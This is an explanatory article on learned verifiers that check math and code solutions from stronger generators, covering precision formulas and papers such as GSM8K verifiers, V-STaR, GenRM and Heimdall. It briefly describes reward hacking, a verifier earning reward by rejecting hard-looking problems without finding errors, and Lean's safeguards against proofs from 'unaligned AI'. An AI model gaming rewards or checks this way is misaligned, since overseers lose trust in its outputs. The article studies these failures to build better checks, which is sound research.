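# Learned verifiers that score solutions from stronger generators

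## What a learned verifier does, and what it means for the generator to be stronger

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model that judges whether a solution to a problem is correct, without access to the right answer. Another model, the generator, produces the solutions. The problems are mostly from mathematics and programming, where a solution is usually either right or wrong. Both models tend to be large language models, and in some systems a single model does both jobs.

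*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of the method, developed at OpenAI. The team sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school word problem from a GPT-3 model, used a second model to estimate the probability that each solution was correct, and returned the solution with the highest estimate. Many newer verifiers give their verdict in words. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies models called generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning about a solution and finish with "Correct" or "Incorrect". Researchers also distinguish outcome verifiers, which learn from whole solutions, each with a single label of right or wrong, from process verifiers, which score a solution step by step. Many papers call these "outcome reward models" and "process reward models".

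A system can use a verifier's scores for selection, search or training. The simplest form of selection is called best-of-n: the generator writes n solutions and the system returns the one with the highest score. A system can also discard every solution the verifier rejects, or keep sampling until the verifier accepts one. In search, the verifier scores unfinished solutions, and the generator extends the high-scoring ones and drops the rest. In training, the score becomes a reward for reinforcement learning, which makes the generator more likely to produce whatever scored well, including wrong solutions. When scores rise in this way but the generator solves no more problems than before, researchers call it reward hacking.

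### Exact checkers, tests and answer matchers

The word "verifier" also covers programs without learned judgement. In *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, V, Rathee and Anand (2025) classify rule-based and symbolic methods alongside trained models. These tools fail in different ways from a learned verifier, so it helps to distinguish them.

A proof assistant is an exact checker. In Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, a small program called the kernel does nothing except check proof terms, which are proofs written out in full. People mostly write proofs with tactics, commands that build the proof term for them. Since the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce, a bug in a tactic cannot let a false proof through. The guarantee applies only to the formal statement, so a person still has to check that it expresses the intended theorem.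 Lean's developers also distinguish honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from proofs meant to mislead. To guard against deliberate deception, including by "unaligned AI", Lean's manual recommends writing the theorem statement in a trusted environment and passing it, along with the proof, to a separate tool. The tool builds the proof in a sandbox and then replays it outside with the kernel, an external checker or both.

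A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A pass shows only that the program works on that input. A sorting function that crashes on empty lists can still pass every test if none of them uses an empty list. Someone also has to write the tests, and a new problem may not have any.

An answer matcher compares the final answer in a solution with a known reference answer. It takes little compute and is mostly reliable, but it only works when the answer is already known, so it suits benchmarks and training data. It can also misjudge equivalent answers that are written differently. V and colleagues give the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", which a simple rule will treat as different answers.

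Learned verifiers inherit some of these weaknesses, because researchers use answer matchers to train and evaluate them. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their training solutions by final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct. Zhou and colleagues likewise count a response as correct if its final answer matches the reference. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used exact matching for tasks with one right answer, and checked answers against the puzzle's rules for tasks such as sudoku that may have several. In much of this literature, "correct" means that the final answer is right, so a verifier that rejects a right answer because the reasoning is poor is scored as wrong.

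### Three ways for a generator to be stronger

Researchers who call a generator stronger than its verifier can mean at least three things. One is that the generator has more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Cobbe and colleagues worked with models of 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and found that a verifier much smaller than its generator still helped a good deal. They suspected that it was relying on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

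A generator can also be stronger in the sense that it solves problems better than the verifier does. Zhou and colleagues measure this with the pass rate, the share of sampled attempts that reach the right answer, which they estimated from 64 samples per problem. Their verifiers were general-purpose language models, so they could have each one solve the same problems and compare its pass rate with the generator's. This comparison isn't possible for a verifier that can only output a score.

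Larger models are often better at solving problems, but a large verifier can still miss most of a smaller generator's errors. In mathematics, a verifier with 72 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-72B) rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, which has fewer than half the verifier's parameters but is a much better solver than the Llama model.

Finally, a generator can be stronger because it gets many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 100 independent tries. The share of problems for which at least one of n samples is correct is called coverage, or pass@n, and it can be far higher than the model's accuracy on a single attempt. To benefit, the system has to pick out a correct solution. The selection gap is the difference between coverage and the accuracy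 of the solutions the system picks. The same 100 tries will contain about 95 wrong solutions, and the verifier could mistake any of them for a correct one. For the 6-billion-parameter models of Cobbe and colleagues, performance began to fall beyond 400 samples per problem, even though the generator itself was unchanged.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Cobbe and colleagues justified their method partly by arguing that verification is generally simpler than generation. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the idea that some tasks take much less work to check than to solve. For example, filling in a Sudoku grid may take an hour, while checking a full grid takes a minute or two. This matters for supervising AI because people or weaker models may still be able to check a future system's answers to problems they cannot solve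 themselves.

The asymmetry holds for factoring. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). Anyone can check the result by multiplying two 135-digit numbers, which takes a laptop a tiny fraction of a second. They don't need to know how Weis found the factors or be good at factoring themselves.

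RSA encryption relies on the same asymmetry with larger numbers, and so far it has held up. Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, reported in December that a paper rumoured to break RSA had not done so. Still, nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. The more general question is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. This is the P versus NP problem, which Eisele notes is still open.

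Checking is easy here because the solver hands over the factors, which are all the evidence a checker needs. If the solver hands over something else, the asymmetry can reverse. Someone can multiply two large primes in an instant, share only the product, and claim that it has exactly two prime factors. No one knows an efficient way to confirm this without factoring the number. V and colleagues point out that some tasks are like this, easy to solve but hard to verify.

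Checking a long written proof can take nearly as much mathematical skill as writing it, because no single calculation settles whether the proof is right. A reader has to follow every step, fill in the details that the author left out, and notice any cases that the author overlooked. A longer proof also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. A checker that wrongly objects to 1% of valid steps, independently each time, will pass a valid 200-step proof only about 13% of the time (0.99 to the power of 200). Making the checker more lenient would help it pass valid proofs, but it would also let more real errors through, and a single missed error is enough to accept a false proof.

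Language models may also fail to exploit the asymmetry where it exists. Zhou and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that verifiers tended to work out their own solution and compare the candidate with it. A verifier that works this way still has to solve the problem. If it gets the problem wrong, it may well reject a correct candidate for not matching its own solution.

### Measuring a verifier

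Two rates describe how well a verifier performs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect solutions it rejects. An incorrect solution that the verifier accepts is a false positive, so the false positive rate is 1 − TNR. Neither rate means much alone, since a verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0. If a verifier outputs a probability, the user has to choose a threshold for acceptance, and a stricter threshold generally raises the TNR and lowers the TPR.

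Someone who relies on a verifier will usually want to know how likely an accepted solution is to be correct. This is the verifier's precision, and it depends on the generator too. Let p be the generator's accuracy, the share of its solutions that are correct. Solutions that are correct and accepted then make up p·TPR of the total, while solutions that are incorrect but accepted make up (1 − p)·(1 − TNR). Precision is the correct part of everything accepted:

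precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·(1 − TNR))

Take a generator with p = 0.4 and a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7. Out of 1,000 solutions:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Incorrect | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Of the 540 accepted solutions, 360 are correct, so precision is 0.67. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as precision minus the generator's own accuracy. Here it is 0.67 − 0.40 = 0.27.

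The formula is easier to reason about in odds. Before any checking, the odds that a solution is correct are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. Acceptance multiplies these odds by TPR / (1 − TNR), which is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 in this example, so they become 2 to 1. The same verifier would have a precision of 0.92 with a generator that is right 80% of the time, and 0.14 with one that is right 5% of the time. Precision measured on a benchmark therefore applies only to generators with similar accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested their verifiers on four correct and four incorrect responses per problem where they could, and reported TPR, TNR and their average, known as balanced accuracy. Changing the proportion of correct solutions does not by itself change these measures.

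When a system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a solution, the probability that the accepted solution is correct equals the verifier's precision on that problem. Lu and colleagues extend this to whole datasets. Across 144 pairings of generator and verifier, the predicted gain tracked the actual gain, and it did so more closely with up to ten attempts per problem than with up to three.

However, an average over many problems can mislead. Suppose the generator with p = 0.4 is right 80% of the time on half of the problems and never right on the other half. Sampling until the verifier accepts a solution then gives a precision of 0.92 on the first half and zero on the second. The system therefore solves 46% of the problems, compared with the 67% calculated from the average p.

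Replacing the generator with a better solver changes two terms in the formula. A higher p raises precision, but if the new generator's mistakes are harder to spot, TNR falls, which lowers precision. Suppose p rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while TNR drops from 0.7 to 0.2, with TPR still at 0.9. Precision is now 0.82, so an accepted solution is more likely to be correct than before. But the generator is already right 80% of the time, so the verifier adds only two percentage points. At a TNR of 0.1 it would add nothing, because it would accept right and wrong solutions at the same rate.

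## Outcome verifiers: training on right and wrong answers, and the effect of data and size

Training an outcome verifier takes many labelled solutions. If the problems come with reference answers, a model can write the solutions and an answer matcher can label them. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers this way in 2021. Most of their recipe is no longer used, but researchers still label training solutions in much the same way.

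### The recipe

The team needed a supply of problems, so it paid contractors to write GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. The team kept 1,000 problems for testing and used the rest as follows:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the contractors' solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data. This model is the generator.
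2. Sample 100 solutions from the generator for each training problem.
3. Label each solution correct or incorrect with an answer matcher.
4. Train a second model, the verifier, on the labelled solutions for one epoch.
5. For each test problem, sample 100 solutions and choose one by best-of-n.

When the team trained a 6-billion-parameter generator for 100 epochs, its accuracy on a single guess kept rising almost throughout. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. Seeing the same data repeatedly had made the model overconfident, and its samples no longer included many different solutions. A verifier needs that variety, both to learn from and to choose from, so the team stopped training the generator after two epochs and gave up some single-guess accuracy.

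The verifier is also a language model, with a small extra component that turns the model's output for one reserved token (a word or part of a word) into a score. The team started each verifier from a copy of its generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3 model, perhaps because the copy already contained information about what the generator's solutions tend to look like.

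The usual training objective for a verifier of this kind is binary cross-entropy, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, set out for outcome verifiers in general. Let s be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 for a solution labelled correct and 0 for one labelled incorrect:

loss = −[y·log(s) + (1 − y)·log(1 − s)]

With cross-entropy, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the label is "correct" and about 2.30 if it is "incorrect", so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared error, (s − y)², by default and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. This is not very surprising, because both losses are lowest on average when the score equals the true probability that the label is "correct". If 70% of similar-looking solutions are labelled "correct",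 a score of 0.7 minimises the average of either loss.

### A score at every token

A verifier can give one score after reading the whole solution, or a score after every token. The team tried both. The label is the same either way, so a token-level verifier has to estimate partway through a solution whether the answer will turn out right. This task is harder and noisier, and the token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up more accurate. The single-score verifier soon began to overfit, improving on the training problems but not on new ones.

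The team's explanation was that scoring every token pushes the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout a solution, when it might otherwise just memorise the right answer to each training problem. A later experiment in the same paper suggests that token-level scoring helped mainly by reducing overfitting. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the verifier with a single score did about as well as the token-level one.

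Token-level scores also show where a verifier changes its estimate. In one example, the score starts high and drops after the solution adds three amounts and gets $64 instead of $88. In another, a verifier with 175 billion parameters accepts a solution that subtracts $400 from the price of the wrong jewel. The team picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common each kind of error is.

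The team also trained the verifier to predict the text of solutions, as the generator does. They weighted the two tasks equally and added the losses. Verifiers trained on both tasks did better than those trained only to judge correctness, probably because learning how solutions are written helps a model tell good ones from bad ones.

### Data and size

With few training problems, fine-tuning a generator and taking its single best guess worked as well as using the verifier, or better. The full training set yields about 750,000 labelled solutions, but these cover only 7,500 problems, and all the correct solutions to a problem share one final answer. A verifier can therefore get many labels right by memorising each problem's answer, which does not help on new problems. Cobbe and colleagues believed that on small datasets, verifiers memorise answers faster than they learn to recognise sound reasoning.

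With the full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem. Adding the verifier therefore helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. However, the smaller system wrote and scored 100 solutions for each problem. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, that took roughly seven times as much computation as a single answer from the large model.

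The 175-billion-parameter verifiers, paired with generators of the same size, needed fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter verifiers to outperform the fine-tuning baseline. This result comes from a single training run at the larger size, whereas the team repeated the other runs three times.

The team also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This is probably partly because a larger generator gets more solutions right, so even a random choice among them would be better. The comparison is useful for deciding how to divide parameters between the two models, but less so for understanding how the verifier works.

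Cobbe and colleagues did not directly test their suspicion that small verifiers rely on coarse cues. Lee and colleagues later ran a related experiment on verifiers with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They took solutions that contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer, kept the final step, and replaced all the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The verifiers' performance dropped significantly, and more so for the larger ones. The swap should have made little difference if the verifiers had merely memorised answers.

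So these verifiers do use the intermediate steps, and larger ones appear to rely on them more. They could still be using coarse cues, because steps taken from elsewhere may conflict with the rest of the solution in ways a superficial reading would catch, such as a number with no source in the problem or earlier steps. A harder test would change one digit in an otherwise sound solution.

Accuracy fell beyond 400 samples per problem. The generator and verifier were the same size in this test, so the generator was stronger only in having more attempts. The team suspected that very large sets of samples include wrong solutions that the verifier happens to score highly. Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the final answer improved results further. Voting worked best among the top three to five solutions with 100 samples, and among about the top 30 with 3,200 samples.

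### Right answers from bad reasoning

An answer matcher labels a solution "correct" if the final answer is right, even when the reasoning is wrong. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, an invalid method that happens to give the right answer, 1/4. They sorted unsound solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model into six types. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. In the type they call "miracle steps", the solution goes through confused or invalid steps and then states the right result without deriving it.

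Memorised answers may be part of the cause. The team made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution.

Estimates of how often right answers rest on flawed reasoning vary widely. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a manual check of a 62-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems. About 8% of the model's right answers rested on incomplete or incorrect reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) puts the share at 26% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with Claude as the judge. *FAPO* (2025) reports that the share stayed near 30% during reinforcement learning even as the model's accuracy improved, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

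The figures from model judges are rough. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step, and found that language models, including GPT-4o, were poor at spotting the same flaws. The human checkers also ignored minor errors that did not affect the answer, which a stricter judge might count. (Wang and colleagues, like many others, call these solutions "false positives", meaning that the answer matcher wrongly accepts them, not a learned verifier.)

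The labels are probably worst on problems that the generator finds hard. Suppose a model solves a problem soundly in two of 100 samples and reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning in one more. A third of the "correct" labels for that problem then go to a faulty solution. The manual check on MATH is consistent with this. On problems where the majority vote was wrong and only one of 256 samples had the right answer, an estimated 30% or so of those right answers had faulty reasoning.

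More data of the same kind will not remove this flaw. A verifier trained on final answers learns to estimate the chance that the final answer is right, so if an unsound shortcut usually leads to right answers, a well-trained verifier should score it highly. That is acceptable for someone who only wants the answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) similarly concluded that, for feedback in general, labels on final answers are an efficient way to get few wrong answers, but getting few reasoning errors takes feedback on the steps or something that approximates it.

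Still, a verifier doesn't necessarily reproduce every bad label. Bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, so a verifier can learn to give it low scores in general. Cobbe and colleagues show one example in which their verifier gave a low score to a solution with a right answer but a faulty explanation.

Better labels can also improve the choice of answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compares verifiers trained on the same solutions with different labels, either from final-answer checks or from a large process verifier's overall assessment based on each step. The verifiers trained on the process verifier's labels did noticeably better in best-of-n. According to the paper, MATH may exaggerate the weakness of final-answer labels, because right answers with bad reasoning are arguably more common there than in other areas.

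### V-STaR: learning from several generations of mistakes

The verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues learned from the mistakes of a single generator trained only on the original data. As generators improve, their mistakes change, and a verifier trained on the old ones may miss the new ones. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by collecting solutions over several rounds. It extends STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which repeatedly trains a model on its own correct solutions and discards the wrong ones, by using those wrong solutions to train the verifier.

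In each of three rounds, the current generator writes 16 solutions to every training problem. A mathematics solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, and a programming solution if it passes the test cases. The correct solutions are added to the generator's training set, and all the solutions are added to the verifier's. The next generator starts from the original pretrained model and trains on the generator's enlarged set. The verifier is trained once, at the end, on everything collected.

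The team trained the verifier with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs. Each pair has a correct solution y⁺ and an incorrect solution y⁻ to the same problem x. The verifier V is a language model, and V(y|x) is the probability it assigns to writing solution y. G is a fixed reference model, fine-tuned only on the original data:

r(x, y) = β·log[V(y|x) / G(y|x)]

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

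Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close V stays to G. The loss falls as V makes the correct solution more likely relative to the incorrect one. At test time, the system ranks solutions by V(y|x), the probability that the verifier would generate y given x.

The V-STaR experiments used Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The generator and verifier were the same size, and the generator's advantage came from its 64 attempts per problem and any skill it had gained over the training rounds. V-STaR was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate in mathematics, and 4 to 12 points more accurate in programming, than earlier methods that either improved the generator alone or trained a verifier on a fixed generator. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter system beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had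 eight worked examples in its prompt, though the smaller system had many more attempts.

A version that drew all 48 solutions per problem in a single round used the same sampling budget but did worse than the multi-round version, so the benefit came partly from gathering mistakes from better generators and not only from having more mistakes. The gains shrank quickly, and a fourth round added just 0.3 points on the programming benchmark MBPP.

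Hosseini and colleagues measured best-of-k accuracy without repeatedly drawing new samples. They scored N solutions once, sorted them from the highest score to the lowest, and calculated how often a random draw of k would have a correct solution on top:

best-of-k = Σ αᵢ·C(N − i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

The sum runs from i = 0 to N − k, where αᵢ is 1 if the solution at position i is correct and 0 if not, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the paper's example, ten solutions ranked by score have the pattern 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. With k = 4, the formula gives 143/210, or 68%, compared with 50% for a random pick.

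By this measure, V-STaR stopped improving much after about 16 samples. On GSM8K it beat a majority vote over final answers, but its lead began to shrink beyond 64 samples. The two methods can disagree because a vote only counts how often an answer appears. In one problem, 20 chickens each get three cups of feed a day, and the flock has already had 40 of the 60 cups. The most common answer for the last meal was 2, from dividing 40 by 20, but the verifier picked a solution with the right answer, 20.

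A verifier trained in the style of Cobbe and colleagues on the same data did worse than the DPO verifier, and on GSM8K it gained nothing from more than four candidates. In Cobbe and colleagues' original result, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates. One possible reason for the difference is that Hosseini and colleagues saved computation by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Their finding that DPO makes better verifiers may not hold when the whole model is trained.

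The DPO verifier also became worse at solving problems as it became better at ranking solutions. Its best-of-64 accuracy rose substantially within 2,000 training updates, but the accuracy of its own solutions began to fall after a small number of updates. This decline may be partly because training disrupted the model's writing rather than its mathematical ability.

### What replaced score-only verifiers, and where they survive

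Researchers who want the most accurate verdicts now generally use generative verifiers, which write out their checking. *Generative Verifiers* reports that they outperform both score-only and DPO verifiers. Lee and colleagues compared the types using the same underlying models and training problems. In 14 subjects, they used 14-billion-parameter verifiers on solutions from five generators, some smaller and some larger than the verifiers (3 to 70 billion parameters). The generative outcome verifier was the most reliable overall. In mathematics, a score-only outcome verifier with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than a majority vote over solutions from a 7-billion-parameter generator.

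Score-only verifiers are still used mainly because they need little compute. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that such a model processes the whole solution in one pass, whereas writing text takes a separate pass for each token. In tests by Lee and colleagues, score-only verification took 0.0005 seconds per solution, while generative outcome verification took 0.0571 seconds, over 100 times as long.

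Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, show what this cheapness is worth. Their verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and their generator 32 billion, so the generator was both far larger and the better solver. Scoring 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025, a competition exam, added about 2% to the computation. Accuracy depended on how the system used the scores:

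| Method, with 32 solutions per problem | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, no verifier | 66.6% |
| Best-of-n | 60.8% |
| Vote weighted by verifier score | 68.8% |

A single attempt was right 51.9% of the time. The small verifier was not reliable enough to choose a solution on its own, but its scores improved a vote. A 32-billion-parameter generative verifier needed about 76 times as much computation to check the same solutions once. It did better only when the total budget exceeded the computation needed to generate about 35 solutions. Below that, Montgomery and colleagues got better results by using the computation to generate more solutions.

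Score-only models are also competitive at predicting which of several responses people prefer, a different task from judging correctness. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares a newer judge model with an 8-billion-parameter score-only model. The score-only model was more accurate on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, and less accurate on two others.

Later training methods still use outcome labels, which mark a solution right or wrong, and researchers now combine them with labels on individual steps. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), adding outcome labels to an existing process verifier raised its best-of-n accuracy on MATH problems from 72.1% to 73.4%, averaged across six generators and samples of 8 to 128 solutions. The paper's own method of combining the two kinds of label reached 74.4%.

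## Generative verifiers: written checking, and the effect of size and repeated votes

A verifier that outputs only a score cannot redo a calculation or work through a doubtful step. *Generative Verifiers*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, introduced GenRM, a method in which the verifier answers in text and can write out its checking before giving its verdict.

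### A verdict as the next word

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and GenRM turns verification into the same task. The verifier reads a problem x and a solution y, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token:

score(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y, question)

The team fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct solutions followed by "Yes" and incorrect solutions followed by "No". If the model puts nearly all its probability on these two words, the loss is the same cross-entropy that score-only verifiers use. Unsurprisingly, this basic version did about as well as a score-only verifier, or slightly better.

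The team also trained the verifier to write correct solutions, much as Cobbe and colleagues had done:

total loss = L(verdicts) + λ·L(correct solutions)

Each L is the usual next-token loss, and λ sets the weight on solving. Some training on solving improved verification on every task, but too much made it worse. On GSM8K, a λ of 1/4 worked well.

In the fuller version, the verifier writes a step-by-step check v before it answers the question:

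score(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y, v, question)

The verifier samples v at random, so a second run may produce a different check and a different score. The team therefore sampled K checks and averaged the results:

score(x, y) = (1/K)·Σ P("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ, question)

The paper calls this majority voting, although it averages probabilities and doesn't count verdicts. Unless stated otherwise, K is 32.

### Training on checks written with the answer in view

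The verifier needs examples of good written checks to learn from, and paying people to write them is expensive. A cheaper option is to have a model check many solutions and keep the checks that end in the right verdict. But a model that guesses will reach the right verdict half the time, so many of the checks kept this way are poor.

The team instead showed the model a reference solution, which could be any model-written solution with the right final answer. This let the model look for the wrong step in a candidate solution without first solving the problem. The team kept the checks whose verdicts matched the answer matcher's label. They dropped every candidate for which half or more of the checks disagreed with that label, since the label might be wrong. They then removed the reference solution from the training examples, so the verifier learned to write checks without it.

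Checks written with a reference made much better training data than checks written without one. Training on several checks per solution also helped, probably because mistakes in individual checks mattered less. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the checks, so the method did not depend on a more capable teacher.

One of the paper's examples shows an error that a written check caught and a score-only verifier missed. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 a month for Netflix. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each" and prices the bundle at 80% of $10, or $8, which gives a new total of $18 and a saving of $42. The score-only verifier gave this solution 0.999. GenRM's written check marks the bundle step as incorrect, calculates 80% of $20 as $16, and gets a saving of $34. GenRM's average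 score over 32 checks was 0.0015. A single confident "Yes" would have raised the average to about 0.03, so none of the checks can have accepted the solution.

The check contains a line headed "Expected Answer", a phrase from the prompt that Gemini received along with the reference solution. At test time the verifier has no reference, so it writes the expected answer itself. It therefore partly solves the problem and compares its answer with the solution's, as Zhou and colleagues also observed in general-purpose models.

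A correct verdict can also come from a faulty check. In another example, John is 28 and was twice as old as Jim 20 years ago. The candidate solution starts with the wrong equation and concludes that Jim is 44. The verifier marks that equation as correct, flags only the last step, and works out the right age, 24. Training that rewards or filters on the verdict alone would count this as a good check.

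### Results from 2024, by task, size and number of votes

Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of GSM8K problems with a single attempt, and 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 verifier chose among 16 of its solutions. On 500 competition problems from MATH, having the verifier choose the best of 32 solutions raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%, even though it had trained only on grade-school problems. The paper describes Gemini 1.0 Pro as more capable than the Gemma models, so the generator was stronger in general ability as well as in its number of attempts. When prompted to check solutions itself, Gemini did worse than the trained Gemma verifiers with the same number of votes.

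Much of the improvement comes from having a trained verifier of any kind. The paper's results on mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, separate the two effects. These verifiers had also trained only on grade-school problems:

| MMLU subject | Generator alone | With score-only verifier | With written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
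| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Written checking added between 0.5 and 3.5 points, with larger gains on the harder subjects. On MATH, GenRM needed only about five solutions per problem to match the score-only verifier's result with 32.

The team tested verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. On MATH, larger verifiers were better both at classifying solutions and at choosing among them, and the generative ones performed best at every size. The largest model also belonged to a newer generation, Gemma 2, so size was not the only difference. On GSM8K, averaging two checks was already better than using only the check the model considered most likely, and adding more checks continued to help at all three sizes. With 16 solutions and 32 checks of each, the verifier writes 512 checks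 per problem, which takes a lot of computation.

The scores are now out of date. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with a model that solved 97.4% of the same 500 MATH problems in a single attempt. Recent work on verifiers mostly uses harder problems and models that already reason at length.

### Heimdall: learning to check by reinforcement learning

GenRM learns by imitating checks, so it depends on the quality of those checks. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) treats verification as a true-or-false problem and trains a model on it by trial and error, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The verifier reads a solution, reasons at any length and gives a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, regardless of the reasoning.

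The training problems came from mathematics competitions. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote 16 solutions to each, and an answer matcher labelled them. Shi and Jin removed the long reasoning before each solution's final write-up.

They also removed every problem whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. If all 16 solutions to a hard problem are wrong, the verifier can earn full reward by rejecting every solution to a problem that looks hard, without finding any errors. Judging by difficulty no longer works when each problem has both correct and incorrect solutions. Training without this filter gave lower accuracy, and the gap widened as training went on.

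The filtered version's accuracy at checking solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to do the same task, reached 80.9%. Early in training, accuracy rose quickly while the length of the checks fluctuated. Later, the checks grew steadily longer and accuracy levelled off. Shi and Jin think this is because the hardest cases need more reasoning. That is plausible, but the fact that length and accuracy both rose during training does not show how much the extra length contributed.

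A majority vote over 64 checks raised accuracy to about 97.5% on AIME 2024. Shi and Jin had used that exam to choose which version of the model to keep, so the 96.0% on AIME 2025 is the fairer figure. Each exam has only 30 problems, although the test included 64 solutions to each.

The gains from voting level off because a majority vote corrects only the errors that a verifier makes in less than half of its checks on a solution. If a verifier judges a solution correctly 70% of the time, a majority of 15 independent checks will be right about 95% of the time, but if it judges the solution correctly only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 21% of the time. Shi and Jin attribute the errors that remained after many votes to biases in the model that more sampling cannot remove.

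These errors weren't always on the hardest problems. On one problem that the generator solved in 67% of attempts, Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions. In its written checks, Heimdall followed the solution's steps and tested results against the problem's conditions. For instance, when a solution derived a formula for a sequence, Heimdall calculated early terms to see whether the formula fitted them. Checking in this way can be easier than solving the problem, because the verifier doesn't have to find the formula.

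Heimdall also judged solutions from two stronger solvers, with 90.1% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 and 89.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy can be high here even if the verifier misses many of the errors, because most of a strong generator's solutions are correct.

To choose a final answer, Shi and Jin combined the checks with a penalty for thin evidence. Suppose the generator writes N solutions, the verifier checks each one M times, and Nₐ solutions give answer a. Let r(a) be the share of checks of those solutions that accept:

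score(a) = r(a) − α·ln(NM) / (Nₐ·M + 1)

They set α to 0.1. With 64 solutions and one check each, an answer that appears once and passes its check scores 0.79, but an answer that appears 20 times and passes 17 of its 20 checks wins with 0.83. With 16 checks per solution, an answer that appears once and passes all of them scores 0.96, which beats a common answer that passes 85% of its checks. The rule relies on the generator's most frequent answers when there are few checks, and more on the verifier when there are many.

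With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the generator, using Heimdall to select answers raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 54.2% for a single attempt to 83.3% with 256 solutions per problem and 64 checks of each solution. Coverage was 93.3%, leaving a selection gap of ten points, or three problems. All three needed spatial reasoning, a weakness of Heimdall's underlying model.

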